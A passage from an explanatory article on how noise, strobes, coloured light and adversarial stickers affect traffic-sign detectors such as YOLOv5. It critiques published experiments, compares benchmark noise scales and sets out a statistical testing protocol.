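| 0.07 | 67.5 | 1.9 | 11.5 dB |
| 0.10 | 80.6 | 1.6 | 10.0 dB |
| 0.13 | 91.9 | 1.4 | 8.9 dB |
| 0.15 | 98.8 | 1.3 | 8.2 dB |

Some papers report the variance of the noise and others the standard deviation, and the two are easy to confuse. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, included noise with σ = 0.01 in their training images. This is a standard deviation of 2.6 grey levels, a tenth of what a variance of 0.01 produces.

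Clipping matters mostly at the stronger noise levels. A black pixel can't get any darker, so clipping removes its negative errors and keeps the positive ones, which makes black areas grey on average. White areas get darker for the same reason. At a variance of 0.15, pure black averages about 39 on the 0 to 255 scale and pure white about 216. Besides adding grain, the noise therefore reduces the average difference between black digits and a white face by nearly a third, compared with 8% at a variance of 0.01.

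Clipping also makes the actual errors smaller than the nominal ones. On a pure black area, noise with a nominal standard deviation of 99 grey levels has a standard deviation of about 58 after clipping.

### Why it matters when the image is resized

Averaging n neighbouring pixels reduces the typical error from σ to σ/√n, because independent errors partly cancel. If a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by averaging each block of 16 pixels, noise with a variance of 0.10 drops from a typical error of 81 grey levels to 20. If the tester adds the noise after shrinking the picture, the detector receives the full 81 levels.

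The method of shrinking the image also affects how much noise remains. Area interpolation averages all the pixels in each block, but plain bilinear interpolation blends only the four nearest, so it can at most halve the typical error, however much it shrinks the image.

Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, measured how the interpolation method used to shrink noisy pictures affects detection. They trained YOLO versions 5, 8, 9, 10 and 11 to find 23 kinds of workshop tools, then added strong salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, to the test pictures before shrinking them. The five versions had an mAP of 75% to 79% with area interpolation and 22% to 29% with bilinear interpolation, compared with 80% to 82% on undisturbed pictures.

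Salt-and-pepper noise is not Gaussian, but averaging reduces both. These detectors had also trained on a milder form of the same noise, so a detector trained only on clean pictures might not do as well, even with area interpolation. In a separate test, Niżeniec and colleagues resized COCO photographs before adding noise, and noise was among the most harmful distortions. They suggest this order as one reason, though the COCO scenes were also much more complex than tools on a plain background.

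Resizing probably enlarged the pictures in the Tunghai test. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) lists GTSRB crops as between 15 and 250 pixels across. YOLOv5 enlarges small pictures to 640 pixels by default, which doesn't average out any noise. In a 40-pixel crop, each wrong pixel would become a blotch about 16 pixels across. A car camera starts with a much larger picture, and if the software shrinks it properly before detection, much of the fine noise disappears.

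### Noise from a real camera

Photons reach the sensor at random moments, so a pixel that collects N photons on average will typically be off by √N. This error, called shot noise, is larger in bright areas but smaller relative to the brightness, because it grows only as the square root of the brightness. The electronics add further errors that don't depend on the light. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a study of models that interpret images and text, lists high temperatures and poor lighting as the causes of Gaussian noise.

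Benchmarks often include a separate test for shot noise. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests the noise resistance of a new kind of network layer, gives the usual formula:

noisy value = clip(k / c), with k drawn from Poisson(c × x)

The Poisson distribution describes random counts, and c is the average count for a white pixel. A smaller c gives more noise. Before clipping, the variance is x/c, so it rises with brightness, whereas additive Gaussian noise has the same variance everywhere.

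This difference is smaller in a finished image file than in the sensor's raw data, because the file's brightness curve is close to a square root, which makes shot noise nearly equal at all brightness levels. Constant noise is therefore a better approximation for an image file than for raw data. It fails mainly in the shadows, where electronic noise dominates and the steep part of the curve amplifies it.

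The same curve gives a rough estimate of how dark a scene would have to be for shot noise to reach the Tunghai levels. A mid-grey pixel that collected 2,000 photons, which is plausible in good light, would have an error of just over one grey level. An error of 25 grey levels corresponds to about five photons. The real figure would differ because this calculation ignores electronic noise and all processing inside the camera, but even the mildest Tunghai level represents a picture taken in very little light.

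The camera's processing also changes the pattern of the noise. Demosaicing spreads each error to neighbouring pixels and other colour channels. Noise reduction then removes much of the fine grain but tends to leave coarser blotches. The noise that reaches the detector is weaker than the sensor's, but the errors of neighbouring pixels are no longer independent. These errors cancel less when the picture is shrunk, so at equal variance this noise could do more harm than artificial noise.

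Gaussian noise itself can't be projected onto a sign the way strobes and coloured light can. A script adds it to the image after the camera captures it, and anyone able to do that inside a car could replace the image altogether. Physically, the test is therefore only a rough imitation of a camera in poor light. It makes more sense as a measure of how much a network depends on fine detail than as an attack.

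Other researchers who wanted to imitate a real camera chose much weaker noise. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (2025) used an error of 10 grey levels, a variance of about 0.0015, for the electronic noise of underwater cameras. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) shows noisy pictures of signs from CCTSDB, a Chinese dataset, beside simulated noise. Such a comparison can show that the two look alike, but not which variance matches a given camera.

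### Forty-three signs at seven noise levels

Lin and colleagues used the same YOLOv5 detector and grades as in their overlay tests. A grade of "poor" means precision or recall below 0.5. They mention seven variances in the text but list only six, leaving out 0.07. The results table includes all seven.

| Variance | Poor | Average | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.03 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
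| 0.05 | 20 | 23 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 29 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 34 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 5 | 0 |

The overall trend is believable, but the first two rows are suspicious. Tripling the variance from 0.01 to 0.03 changed none of the three counts, yet a proportionally smaller increase to 0.05 removed all 12 good results. The group may have copied a row by mistake or tested the same pictures twice. The identical counts could also be a coincidence, since detection can get worse without crossing a grade boundary. Until someone repeats the test, the row for 0.01 is the less certain of the two, because its results look too bad for its noise level.

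The paper's text doesn't always match its table. The text describes recognition as poor from a variance of 0.05, but at that level the table rates slightly more signs as average than as poor. The text also names "drive on the left" as the only sign still recognised at higher variances, but the table still rates five signs as average at 0.15. The paper's statement that the noise was effective "in the range of 0.4–0.6" refers to precision and recall, not variance.

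The conclusion calls noise the "worst" of the three kinds of interference. This presumably means the least effective, since the striped overlay made all 43 signs poor. That ranking depends on the strengths the group happened to choose. The mildest noise made fewer signs poor than any coloured overlay, and the strongest made more signs poor than even the yellow overlay, which made 34 poor.

### Missed signs and wrong signs

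Precision fell less than recall. Lin and colleagues, who show the values only as scatterplots, report that precision stayed above 0.5 in most cases and that the detector usually named a sign correctly once it had found it. Low recall must therefore account for most of the poor grades.

This is expected if noise mainly lowers the detector's confidence. Fewer boxes then exceed the cut-off, and those that do are the ones with the highest confidence scores. Random grain also rarely looks like a sign, and the tight GTSRB crops leave little room for false alarms.

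The same pattern appeared in whole street scenes. Temel and colleagues used video-editing software to add 12 kinds of disturbance, each at five levels, to 49 videos of Belgian roads. They tested the two best programs from a 2017 competition on 15 of the videos and their disturbed copies. Noise reduced average recall by 62%, from 0.18 to 0.07, while average precision stayed at 0.50. Noise was the only one of the 12 disturbances that left precision almost unchanged.

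Those programs were weak even without noise, with one finding 29% of the signs and the other 7%. One of them also tried to recognise the type of disturbance and remove noise before looking for signs. The group set the noise levels by eye, so they are hard to compare with those in other tests. Level 1 was meant to have no visible effect on the signs, and level 5 to make small, distant signs almost impossible to see. The software settings for the five levels were 20, 40, 60, 70 and 71, so the top two were almost identical.

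On the road, a detector with high precision and low recall would mostly miss signs instead of showing wrong ones. That is the safer error for a driver who is also watching the road. But if the car misses a lower speed limit, the display may keep showing the old one, and the driver can't tell from the display that a sign was missed.

A car's camera captures each sign in many frames, and the noise is different in each one. If a detector found a sign in 40% of frames and its failures were independent, it would miss the sign in ten consecutive frames only 0.6% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, because the light stays poor and the sign stays small for many frames. Even so, judging by recall on single pictures probably exaggerates how many signs a car would miss completely.

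### An error rate from a different experiment

Lin and colleagues treat a variance of 0.1 as a threshold because, they write, it causes an error rate of 87.15% in sign recognition. They cite Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, for the figure. That paper does report 87.15%, but not for traffic signs or Gaussian noise.

It comes from a test of a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the photographs with the fast gradient sign method, an optimised attack:

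change = ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the image)

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the network's error. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.1, the network got 87.15% of the pictures wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

The two values of 0.1 also measure different things. In the attack, 0.1 is the size of the change to each pixel, so the mean square change is 0.01, a tenth of the Gaussian noise's variance of 0.1. The brightness scales differ too, because Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed their images to have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

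They explain why direction matters with a simple linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value changes by ε in the harmful direction, the effects add up and the score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with √n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so random changes of the same size would shift the score by only about 1/55 as much. Real networks aren't linear, but the comparison shows why random changes and deliberately harmful ones aren't interchangeable.

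Goodfellow and colleagues write that random noise will in many cases have "essentially no effect". They were discussing noise as a training method, and their statement shouldn't be applied to errors as large as 80 grey levels. But their paper gives no reason to expect an 87% error rate from Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1.

The Tunghai results don't show a threshold there either. The number of poor signs rises from 29 at 0.07 to 34 at 0.10 and 37 at 0.13. The largest jump is between 0.03 and 0.05.

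### The ImageNet-C scale

ImageNet-C is a better benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, adding artificial corruption to photographs of everyday objects at five levels of severity. The five constants for Gaussian noise are in the code of yamle, a software library that adapts the original program. *ConwayNet* lists the same values for standard images, then adds four stronger ones, up to σ = 1.2.

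The yamle code uses weaker noise for smaller images. The table converts its constants to variances for comparison with the Tunghai test.

| Severity | Standard deviation, images of 65 pixels or more | Variance, 65 pixels or more | Variance, 64 pixels | Variance, 32 pixels or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0064 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.0324 | 0.0144 | 0.0064 |
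| 4 | 0.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0225 | 0.0081 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.1444 | 0.0324 | 0.0100 |

The Tunghai test covers almost the full range of the scale for larger images. Its mildest level falls between severities 1 and 2, a variance of 0.03 falls just below severity 3, and a variance of 0.15 falls slightly above severity 5.

However, many GTSRB crops are much smaller. For a picture 32 pixels across, the mildest Tunghai level equals severity 5. The weaker constants for small pictures make sense because a digit on a small sign may be only two or three pixels wide, leaving a network few pixels to average out the errors. A variance of 0.01 is therefore moderate noise for a 200-pixel crop and severe noise for a 30-pixel one, and the Tunghai counts combine crops of both sizes.

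Even severity 1 doesn't represent everyday picture quality. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* compares corruptions from robustness benchmarks with distortions meant to imitate plausible losses of image quality. The benchmark corruptions generally lowered detection scores more, which the study attributes to a design that disrupts the structure of a picture more aggressively.

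### How other networks cope with noise

Researchers knew about this weakness long before the Tunghai tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2017 study in which people recognised images with Gaussian noise or blur better than convolutional networks did, even after the networks had trained on such images. Another study from that year used random black and white pixels to make Google's image-recognition service fail.

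*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) extended the ImageNet-C corruptions to detectors. Faster R-CNN kept an average of about 50% of its clean score on COCO photographs across 15 kinds of corruption and all five severities. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects, it kept 33%. These averages include blur, weather and compression, so they don't measure the effect of noise alone.

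The same study found that the size of the change to the pixels is a poor predictor of how much detection suffers. Fog and added brightness change almost every pixel but leave edges and shapes intact, and the detector still performed fairly well. Impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise changes far fewer pixels but harmed detection much more. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, shows the same contrast between noise and fog in newer models. Gaussian noise cut the score of one model, SINet-v2, by 23%, from 0.734 to 0.566, while fog lowered it by no more than about 3%.

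Newer networks still differ greatly in their sensitivity to noise:

| Test | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil handwriting, ConvNeXt | 30 grey levels | 97.81% correct, against 97.82% without noise |
| Open or closed eyes, DeiT-Tiny | Mild | Score of 0.97 |
| Open or closed eyes, DeiT-Tiny | Severe | Score of 0.81 |
| Open or closed eyes, MobileNetV3-Large | Mild | Score of 0.46 |

The first row comes from *uTHCD-C* (2026), where other networks with similar accuracy on clean images did much worse under the same noise. The other rows come from *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a study of cameras that monitor drivers. Its score averages the results for open and closed eyes, and 1 is perfect. Under mild noise, MobileNetV3-Large and another small network, ShuffleNetV2, classified almost every eye as closed. All of these networks are classifiers with easier tasks than finding signs in a street,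 but their results show that the decline of one YOLOv5 model is a poor guide to how much noise will affect a different network.

YOLOv5's age probably isn't the main reason for the Tunghai results. In tests by Niżeniec and colleagues, it did slightly better under strong noise than versions 8 to 11 when the pictures were shrunk by area interpolation, and about as well as most of them with bilinear interpolation. A more robust design doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Differences in Detection* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise of severity 3 still strongly affected Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, even with a feature-extraction network built for robustness. The noise also made the detector find a few objects it had missed in the clean pictures. This can happen because random changes can raise a borderline confidence score as well as lower it.

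Detectors score lower in real darkness, but the size of the loss varies between studies. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on daytime driving scenes, and its score fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night, a loss of 28%. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports a loss of 63% at night for DETR, a transformer-based detector. Neither loss is due to noise alone, because night scenes also have headlights, deep shadows and less colour.

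*YOLO-LLTS* (2025) presents a detector for traffic signs in low light. On GTSDB-night, a night version of the German detection benchmark, the detector had a precision of 77.1% and a recall of 62.4%, both higher than the next-best detector tested. On CCTSDB2021, a Chinese collection of sign images, its precision was 88.8% and its recall was 81.1%. On both, it missed signs more often than it reported wrong ones, as the Tunghai detector did under artificial noise.

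## How to design a test and read an accuracy drop

In the experiments on strobes, coloured light and noise, failure rates ranged from almost zero to nearly 100%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between networks, but much of it comes from what the testers compared, how strong they made the interference and what they counted. A careless choice in any of these can produce a large accuracy drop when the interference had little effect, or hide a drop that matters.

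### One question, fixed in advance

An experiment can answer the question "Does 120 Hz flicker make this detector miss more speed-limit signs than steady light of equal brightness?" because the question names the disturbance, the comparison and the error to count. "Are sign detectors vulnerable to strobes?" is too vague, because the answer depends on how strong a strobe the tester uses.

The tester should also decide in advance how to group the images. In *Comparison of Attacks on Traffic Sign Detection Models for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin and Chen split their 40 strobe photographs at a shutter speed of 1/2000 second. In the faster group, the classifier was 20 percentage points more accurate than YOLOv5 (65% against 45%). Their conclusion instead cites the results at 1/6000 second and faster, where the gap is 33 points (66.7% against 33.3%). Only 15 photographs meet that condition, so the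 gap is 10 correct answers against 5. Nothing suggests that Lin and Chen picked the second boundary for its result, but with enough boundaries to choose from, one will often show a large gap by chance.

### A clean baseline from the same spot

A score under interference means little without the score for the same sign, camera and distance in ordinary light. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed 100 pictures of stop signs, both unaltered and with patterns designed to fool a YOLO detector. They photographed the prints from two distances and counted how many signs the detector found.

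| Print | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign pattern | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative pattern (many small steps) | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS pattern (a search for a smaller change) | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres, the detector found 27% of the prints with the iterative pattern and 28% of the unaltered prints, so the pattern explains little of the low detection rate. At half a metre, the same pattern lowered the rate by 36 points. The rate for the L-BFGS prints at 1.5 metres was five points higher than for the unaltered ones, which is probably chance and gives an idea of how much such percentages vary.

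A benchmark score can't replace this baseline. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained a classifier that scored 95.7% on a version of the GTSRB test set with American stop signs swapped in. It scored 99.4% on their own 181 photographs of stop signs, so the benchmark underestimated accuracy in their setting, and it could just as easily overestimate accuracy for a phone in a dim room.

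Eykholt and colleagues paired every disturbed image with a clean one from the same distance and angle, and counted only signs that the classifier could read to begin with. For any wrong answer, the measure is

failure rate = (pairs right when clean and wrong when disturbed) / (pairs right when clean)

Counting only the signs that the network reads correctly without interference keeps a tester from blaming the interference for signs the network couldn't read anyway. It also leaves out the pairs in which the interference helped, which do occur. A full report therefore gives four counts: pairs read correctly both times, pairs misread both times, pairs read correctly only without interference, and pairs read correctly only with it.

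### Severity in measurable units

For a strobe or a coloured lamp, the tester should report how much light reaches the sign from the lamp and how much from everything else, both in lux, so that other people can compare the test with a street at dusk. "A translucent overlay at 50% opacity" doesn't allow this comparison because it doesn't correspond to any particular lamp. For noise, the tester should give the variance, the brightness scale and the size of the picture.

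Testing at one level of severity is rarely enough. The striped overlay in *Simulated Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition of Autonomous Vehicles* made all 43 kinds of sign "poor". Stripes half as strong might have done the same, or almost nothing. Once every sign has failed, it's impossible to tell whether the disturbance was slightly or hugely excessive. Testing at several levels, from one that should be harmless to one that nearly always causes a failure, gives a curve of accuracy against severity. The part that matters is the range real lamps can reach.

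A camera's automatic exposure adjusts to the brightness of the whole scene, so replacing a black wall behind the sign with a white one changes how the sign appears in the image. Locking the exposure isolates the effect of the light on the image, while leaving it on automatic comes closer to what a car would record. Both tests are reasonable, but their results shouldn't be averaged together.

### Controls that separate possible causes

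Comparing a strobe with a steady lamp of equal brightness separates the effect of flashing from the effect of added light. Domeke and colleagues used such a lamp, along with randomly timed flashes, in their indoor camera tests.

A strobe and a steady lamp with the same light-meter reading usually match only in average brightness, because the meter averages over the flashes. If the strobe is on for a tenth of the time, each flash is ten times as bright as the steady lamp. A short exposure that coincides with a flash may therefore saturate the sensor when the steady lamp would not. Comparing regular flashes with randomly timed ones isolates the effect of the rhythm, as long as both have the same peak and average brightness.

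The choice of control can reverse a result. On the Raspberry Pi HQ, one of the cameras that Domeke and colleagues tested, the median picture under regular pulses was 41.5% darker than under steady light but 269.4% brighter than under random flashes. Random flashes had apparently darkened the picture much more than regular pulses had.

The matching control for a spot of light is a randomly aimed beam. *WIP* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023), a work-in-progress paper for a vehicle-security workshop, describes shining an infrared laser at a stop sign and a 25 mph sign indoors. People can't see this light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as a white and purple spot. The researchers used software to search for the most harmful position on each sign, then aimed the beam by hand at ten arbitrary positions for comparison. Without the laser, the classifiers read every image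 correctly.

| Sign | Misread with random beam | Misread with optimised beam | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6.75% | 100% | about 15 |
| 25 mph limit | 34% | 100% | about 3 |

The random beam shows the effect of any such spot, and the search adds the rest. The search accounted for nearly all of the effect on the stop sign. But a third of the speed-limit sign images failed under a random beam, which would matter more to somebody worried about stray light.

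The two ratios are of limited use because both optimised results are at the 100% ceiling. Each ratio therefore depends entirely on the random result, and grows without limit as that result approaches zero. The search added 93 percentage points for one sign and 66 for the other. These figures don't show that speed-limit signs are more fragile, because the spot had the same diameter on both signs and so covered a larger share of the smaller one. The signs were also tested on different classifiers. One was trained on GTSRB and took images 30 pixels wide, while the other was trained on American signs and took images 60 pixels wide.

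Aiming by hand is not quite random, since people tend to aim near the middle. A random number generator would be a better way to choose the aim points.

### Photographs, frames and approaches

Sato and colleagues collected 400 images per sign with the random beam, taking ten frames at each combination of ten positions and four backgrounds. The 6.75% for the stop sign is therefore 27 images. Consecutive frames of a motionless sign differ only by slight sensor noise, so those 27 failures could come from as few as three of the 40 combinations. The optimised result comes from 40 images, ten frames on each of four backgrounds, with the spot in its best position.

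Counting every frame of a video as a separate trial makes an experiment look much bigger than it is. Eykholt and colleagues reduced duplication in their road tests by keeping only every tenth frame. They reasoned that a car would probably classify only some frames and then take a majority vote. Keeping every fifteenth frame gave similar results. But dropping frames doesn't add signs or roads, and each of these tests still came from two consecutive videos of one sign.

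An average over frames also loses the order of events. If a detector finds a sign in every second frame, its recall is 50% and a tracker can easily bridge the gaps. Recall is also 50% if the detector misses the sign for the first half of the approach and finds it for the second, but then the car detects it late. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case, in which two detectors found a stop sign with stickers on it only when the camera was three to four feet away. An average counts those last few frames as successes, although they would be useless to a driver.

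Guo and colleagues measured how steady the labels were within windows of 1.5 seconds, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of frames in the window that received label i. H is zero if every frame has the same label and rises as the labels spread out. Their unsynchronised stripes gave a mean entropy of 2.55. If they used base-2 logarithms, as in the formula, that is about what six equally common labels would give. Entropy can't replace accuracy, because a sign that always gets the right label and a sign that always gets the same wrong label both have zero entropy. A version of their system that didn't adjust to the car's movement had an entropy of only 0.50, even though 48.2% of its frames were wrong.

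The most meaningful unit for driving is the whole approach to a sign, scored by a rule the tester sets beforehand, such as "the right label in most frames before the last 20 metres". The disadvantage is that each drive gives only one approach, even if it produces hundreds of frames, so a large sample takes many drives.

### What grades and averages hide

The April 2025 Tunghai paper sorts the signs into good, average and poor, with boundaries at 0.8 and 0.5. Grades are easy to read, but they exaggerate changes near a boundary and conceal changes elsewhere. These four made-up signs show how:

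| Sign | Recall, clean | Recall, disturbed | Drop | Change of grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | good to average |
| B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 | none |
| C | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | average to poor |
| D | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 | none |

Judged by changes in grade, the interference appears to have affected signs A and C but not B and D, which is the reverse of what happened. The lowest grade is especially wide, since it includes both signs that the detector never finds and signs that it still finds 49% of the time.

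The paper also gives no grades for clean images. It reports overall precision and recall above 0.9, but several signs could still be poor with averages that high. If 38 kinds of sign had a recall of 0.97 and the other five 0.45, the mean would still be 0.91. Some of the seven signs that were poor under the mildest noise may therefore have been poor without any noise. Listing the clean and disturbed values for all 43 signs would settle this and take less than a page.

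*Simulated Attacks and Defenses Using Traffic Sign Recognition Machine Learning Models* keeps only the most confident answer from each video. This makes the measure depend partly on the video's length, because a longer video gives the detector more chances to produce one very confident answer, right or wrong.

### Comparing a classifier with a detector

A detector has to find a sign as well as identify it, while a classifier is given signs that the tester has already cropped. The classifier also has no confidence cut-off to meet. When both are tested on the same pictures and the classifier scores higher, as in the December Tunghai tests, the gap reflects both the interference and these differences in the task.

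The crop can change the result. In tests by Lu, Sibai and colleagues, a YOLO detector found the stop sign in 30% of full photographs but in only 11% of tight crops from them, probably because it had learned from whole scenes and used the background. When Sato and colleagues randomly shifted their hand-drawn boxes, the optimised beam worked less often on the stop sign but still worked every time on the speed-limit sign. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced their careful crops with looser ones, the share of images given the attackers' chosen label fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on the other. Most of the remaining images were still given another wrong label.

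A fair comparison between YOLOv5 and a sign classifier tests both on the same street scenes. A detector that only locates signs supplies the crops for the classifier, and the tester counts misses, wrong labels and false alarms for the detector and classifier together. If the test is only about naming signs, the tester can ignore YOLOv5's confidence cut-off and take its highest-scoring label for each sign.

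Average confidence doesn't help to rank the two models either. A classifier usually divides a total of 100% among its labels, so it can be 97% confident simply because the other 42 labels score lower. YOLOv5 multiplies its label score by a score for whether an object is present, so a label score of 0.97 and an object score of 0.41 give a confidence of 0.40. The averages of 96.8% and 38.8% in the December strobe test could therefore come from two networks with equally high label scores.

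The September Tunghai paper defines confidence differently, as the probability of an object multiplied by the predicted box's overlap with the true box. But a detector running on live video has no true box to compare with, so the score it shows can only be the network's own estimate.

### The dispute over altered stop signs

In 2017 and 2018, two American research groups argued over the difference between classifiers and detectors. As *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts, Kurakin and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that adversarial examples could work in the physical world. It was not yet clear whether such a pattern would still work as a moving car's distance and angle to the sign changed.

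In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that they expected a car to read an altered sign correctly in most frames. Their printed patterns had lost most of their effect on the detector at the longer distance. That same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues released a study in which they searched for sticker patterns using photographs from many distances and angles. One set of black and white stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit 45" in all 15 laboratory images and 84.8% of the road frames.

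In October, Lu and colleagues reported that these altered signs did not fool two standard detectors. They thought the result was so clear that "there is no point in significance testing". It was clear, but nobody had designed the patterns to fool a detector. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim that detectors were immune.

Two months later, members of the same sceptical group fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used 12 videos of stop signs to search for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score across all of them. A tiny change could hide a sign in a single image, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign drastically. They printed three such patterns. All three reliably fooled the detector when the researchers inserted them into videos digitally, but two of the printed signs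 fooled it only occasionally. The third and most extreme one fooled it more often, perhaps partly because it didn't stand out well against a tree.

The sticker group also redesigned its method. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported that attacking detectors required simulating a wider range of conditions than attacking classifiers. Early patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture. The full study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), therefore placed and rotated the sign at random during the search, and tried to lower the highest stop-sign score in any of the detector's boxes. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

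| Detector | Altered sign | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Full poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| YOLOv2 | Two stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Full poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The researchers had designed the patterns for YOLOv2 only, so the Faster R-CNN rows show how well they carried over to another detector. These rows are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The tables don't include an unaltered sign, and Faster R-CNN reported only boxes with a score of at least 80%, so it may have missed some ordinary stop signs too. Each figure also comes from a few seconds of video. (The study ran the same videos through both detectors, yet the frame totals differ, for reasons it doesn't explain.)

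Even so, the YOLOv2 results showed that a physical pattern designed to hide a sign from a detector could do so in most frames. Both groups had been right about what they had tested. But the sceptics' negative result didn't show that detectors would withstand a better method, and the early success against classifiers was little evidence about detectors. The same caution applies to strobes and coloured light, whether or not a test finds an effect.

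### Twenty-seven photographs against eighteen

In the December strobe test, the classifier named 27 of 40 photographs correctly and YOLOv5 named 18. Suppose for a moment that the comparison was fair and that the photographs were independent. A 95% confidence interval then gives the range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well. Wilson's formula works for small samples:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

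Here p is the observed share, n is the number of photographs and z is 1.96. The interval is 52% to 80% for the classifier (p = 0.675) and 31% to 60% for YOLOv5 (p = 0.45).

The intervals overlap between 52% and 60%, but the overlap doesn't show whether the models differ. A standard test for two separate sets of photographs gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.07, depending on the version of the test. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

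That test is the wrong one here because both models saw the same 40 photographs. Only the photographs that one model got right and the other got wrong can show which model is better. McNemar's test treats each of these disagreements as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would favour one side at least as strongly.

The classifier had nine more correct answers, so it must have won nine more of these disagreements than YOLOv5. Lin and Chen don't report how many there were. The totals allow anything from nine to 35:

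| Only the classifier right | Only YOLOv5 right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 22 | 13 | 0.18 |

The same headline scores could therefore reflect strong evidence for a difference or hardly any. Readers could have determined which if the paper had reported one more number.

All of these calculations assume that the photographs are independent. But Lin and Chen took five at each shutter speed, and if one speed made the picture too dark, it probably affected all five. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of five and a guessed correlation of 0.5, 40 photographs are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The classifier's interval then widens to 41–86% and YOLOv5's to 23–70%.

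No such correction can make up for having only one sign. The photographs can show how two models handled that 30 km/h sign under that lamp, but they provide a sample of only one sign for judging how the models handle speed-limit signs in general.

Perfect scores need confidence intervals too. If the 40 optimised images of Sato and colleagues were independent, 40 failures out of 40 would put the true failure rate above 91%. If each background counts as a single trial, the result is four out of four, and the interval starts at 51%. A detector that misses nothing in 40 independent trials could still have a true miss rate of about 7%.

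Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials. Near a success rate of 50%, 40 independent trials give a margin of about 15 points, 100 give 10 and 400 give 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 200 trials in each condition. Matching each trial with interference to one without it reduces the number needed. If the detector succeeds only without interference in 12% of pairs and only with it in 2%, about 110 pairs give the same chance of detecting the drop.

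### A protocol for strobes, colour and noise

A convincing test doesn't need expensive equipment, but it needs more signs and more comparisons than any of the Tunghai experiments had.

1. Write down the question, the main measure, the confidence cut-off and the planned comparisons before recording anything.
2. Use a detector that has trained on whole street scenes, and test it on whole scenes. Include some without signs, so that false alarms can show up.
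3. Choose several kinds of sign, including speed limits that differ by one digit and signs with a unique shape. Use many physical signs or locations, around 100 if the aim is to detect a ten-point drop.
4. At each distance, record the clean scene, the controls and the interference from the same spot with the same camera, in random order. Log the exposure of every image.
5. Test at least four levels of severity, and include levels that ordinary lamps or real low-light pictures reach.
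6. Count misses, wrong labels and false alarms separately. Give the clean and disturbed results for each kind of sign, the four paired counts, and a precision–recall curve.
7. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole signs or whole approaches, and keep all frames of one sign together.
8. Publish the images and the model's raw output, so that others can apply a different cut-off.

The units and controls depend on the kind of interference:

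| | Strobe | Coloured light | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
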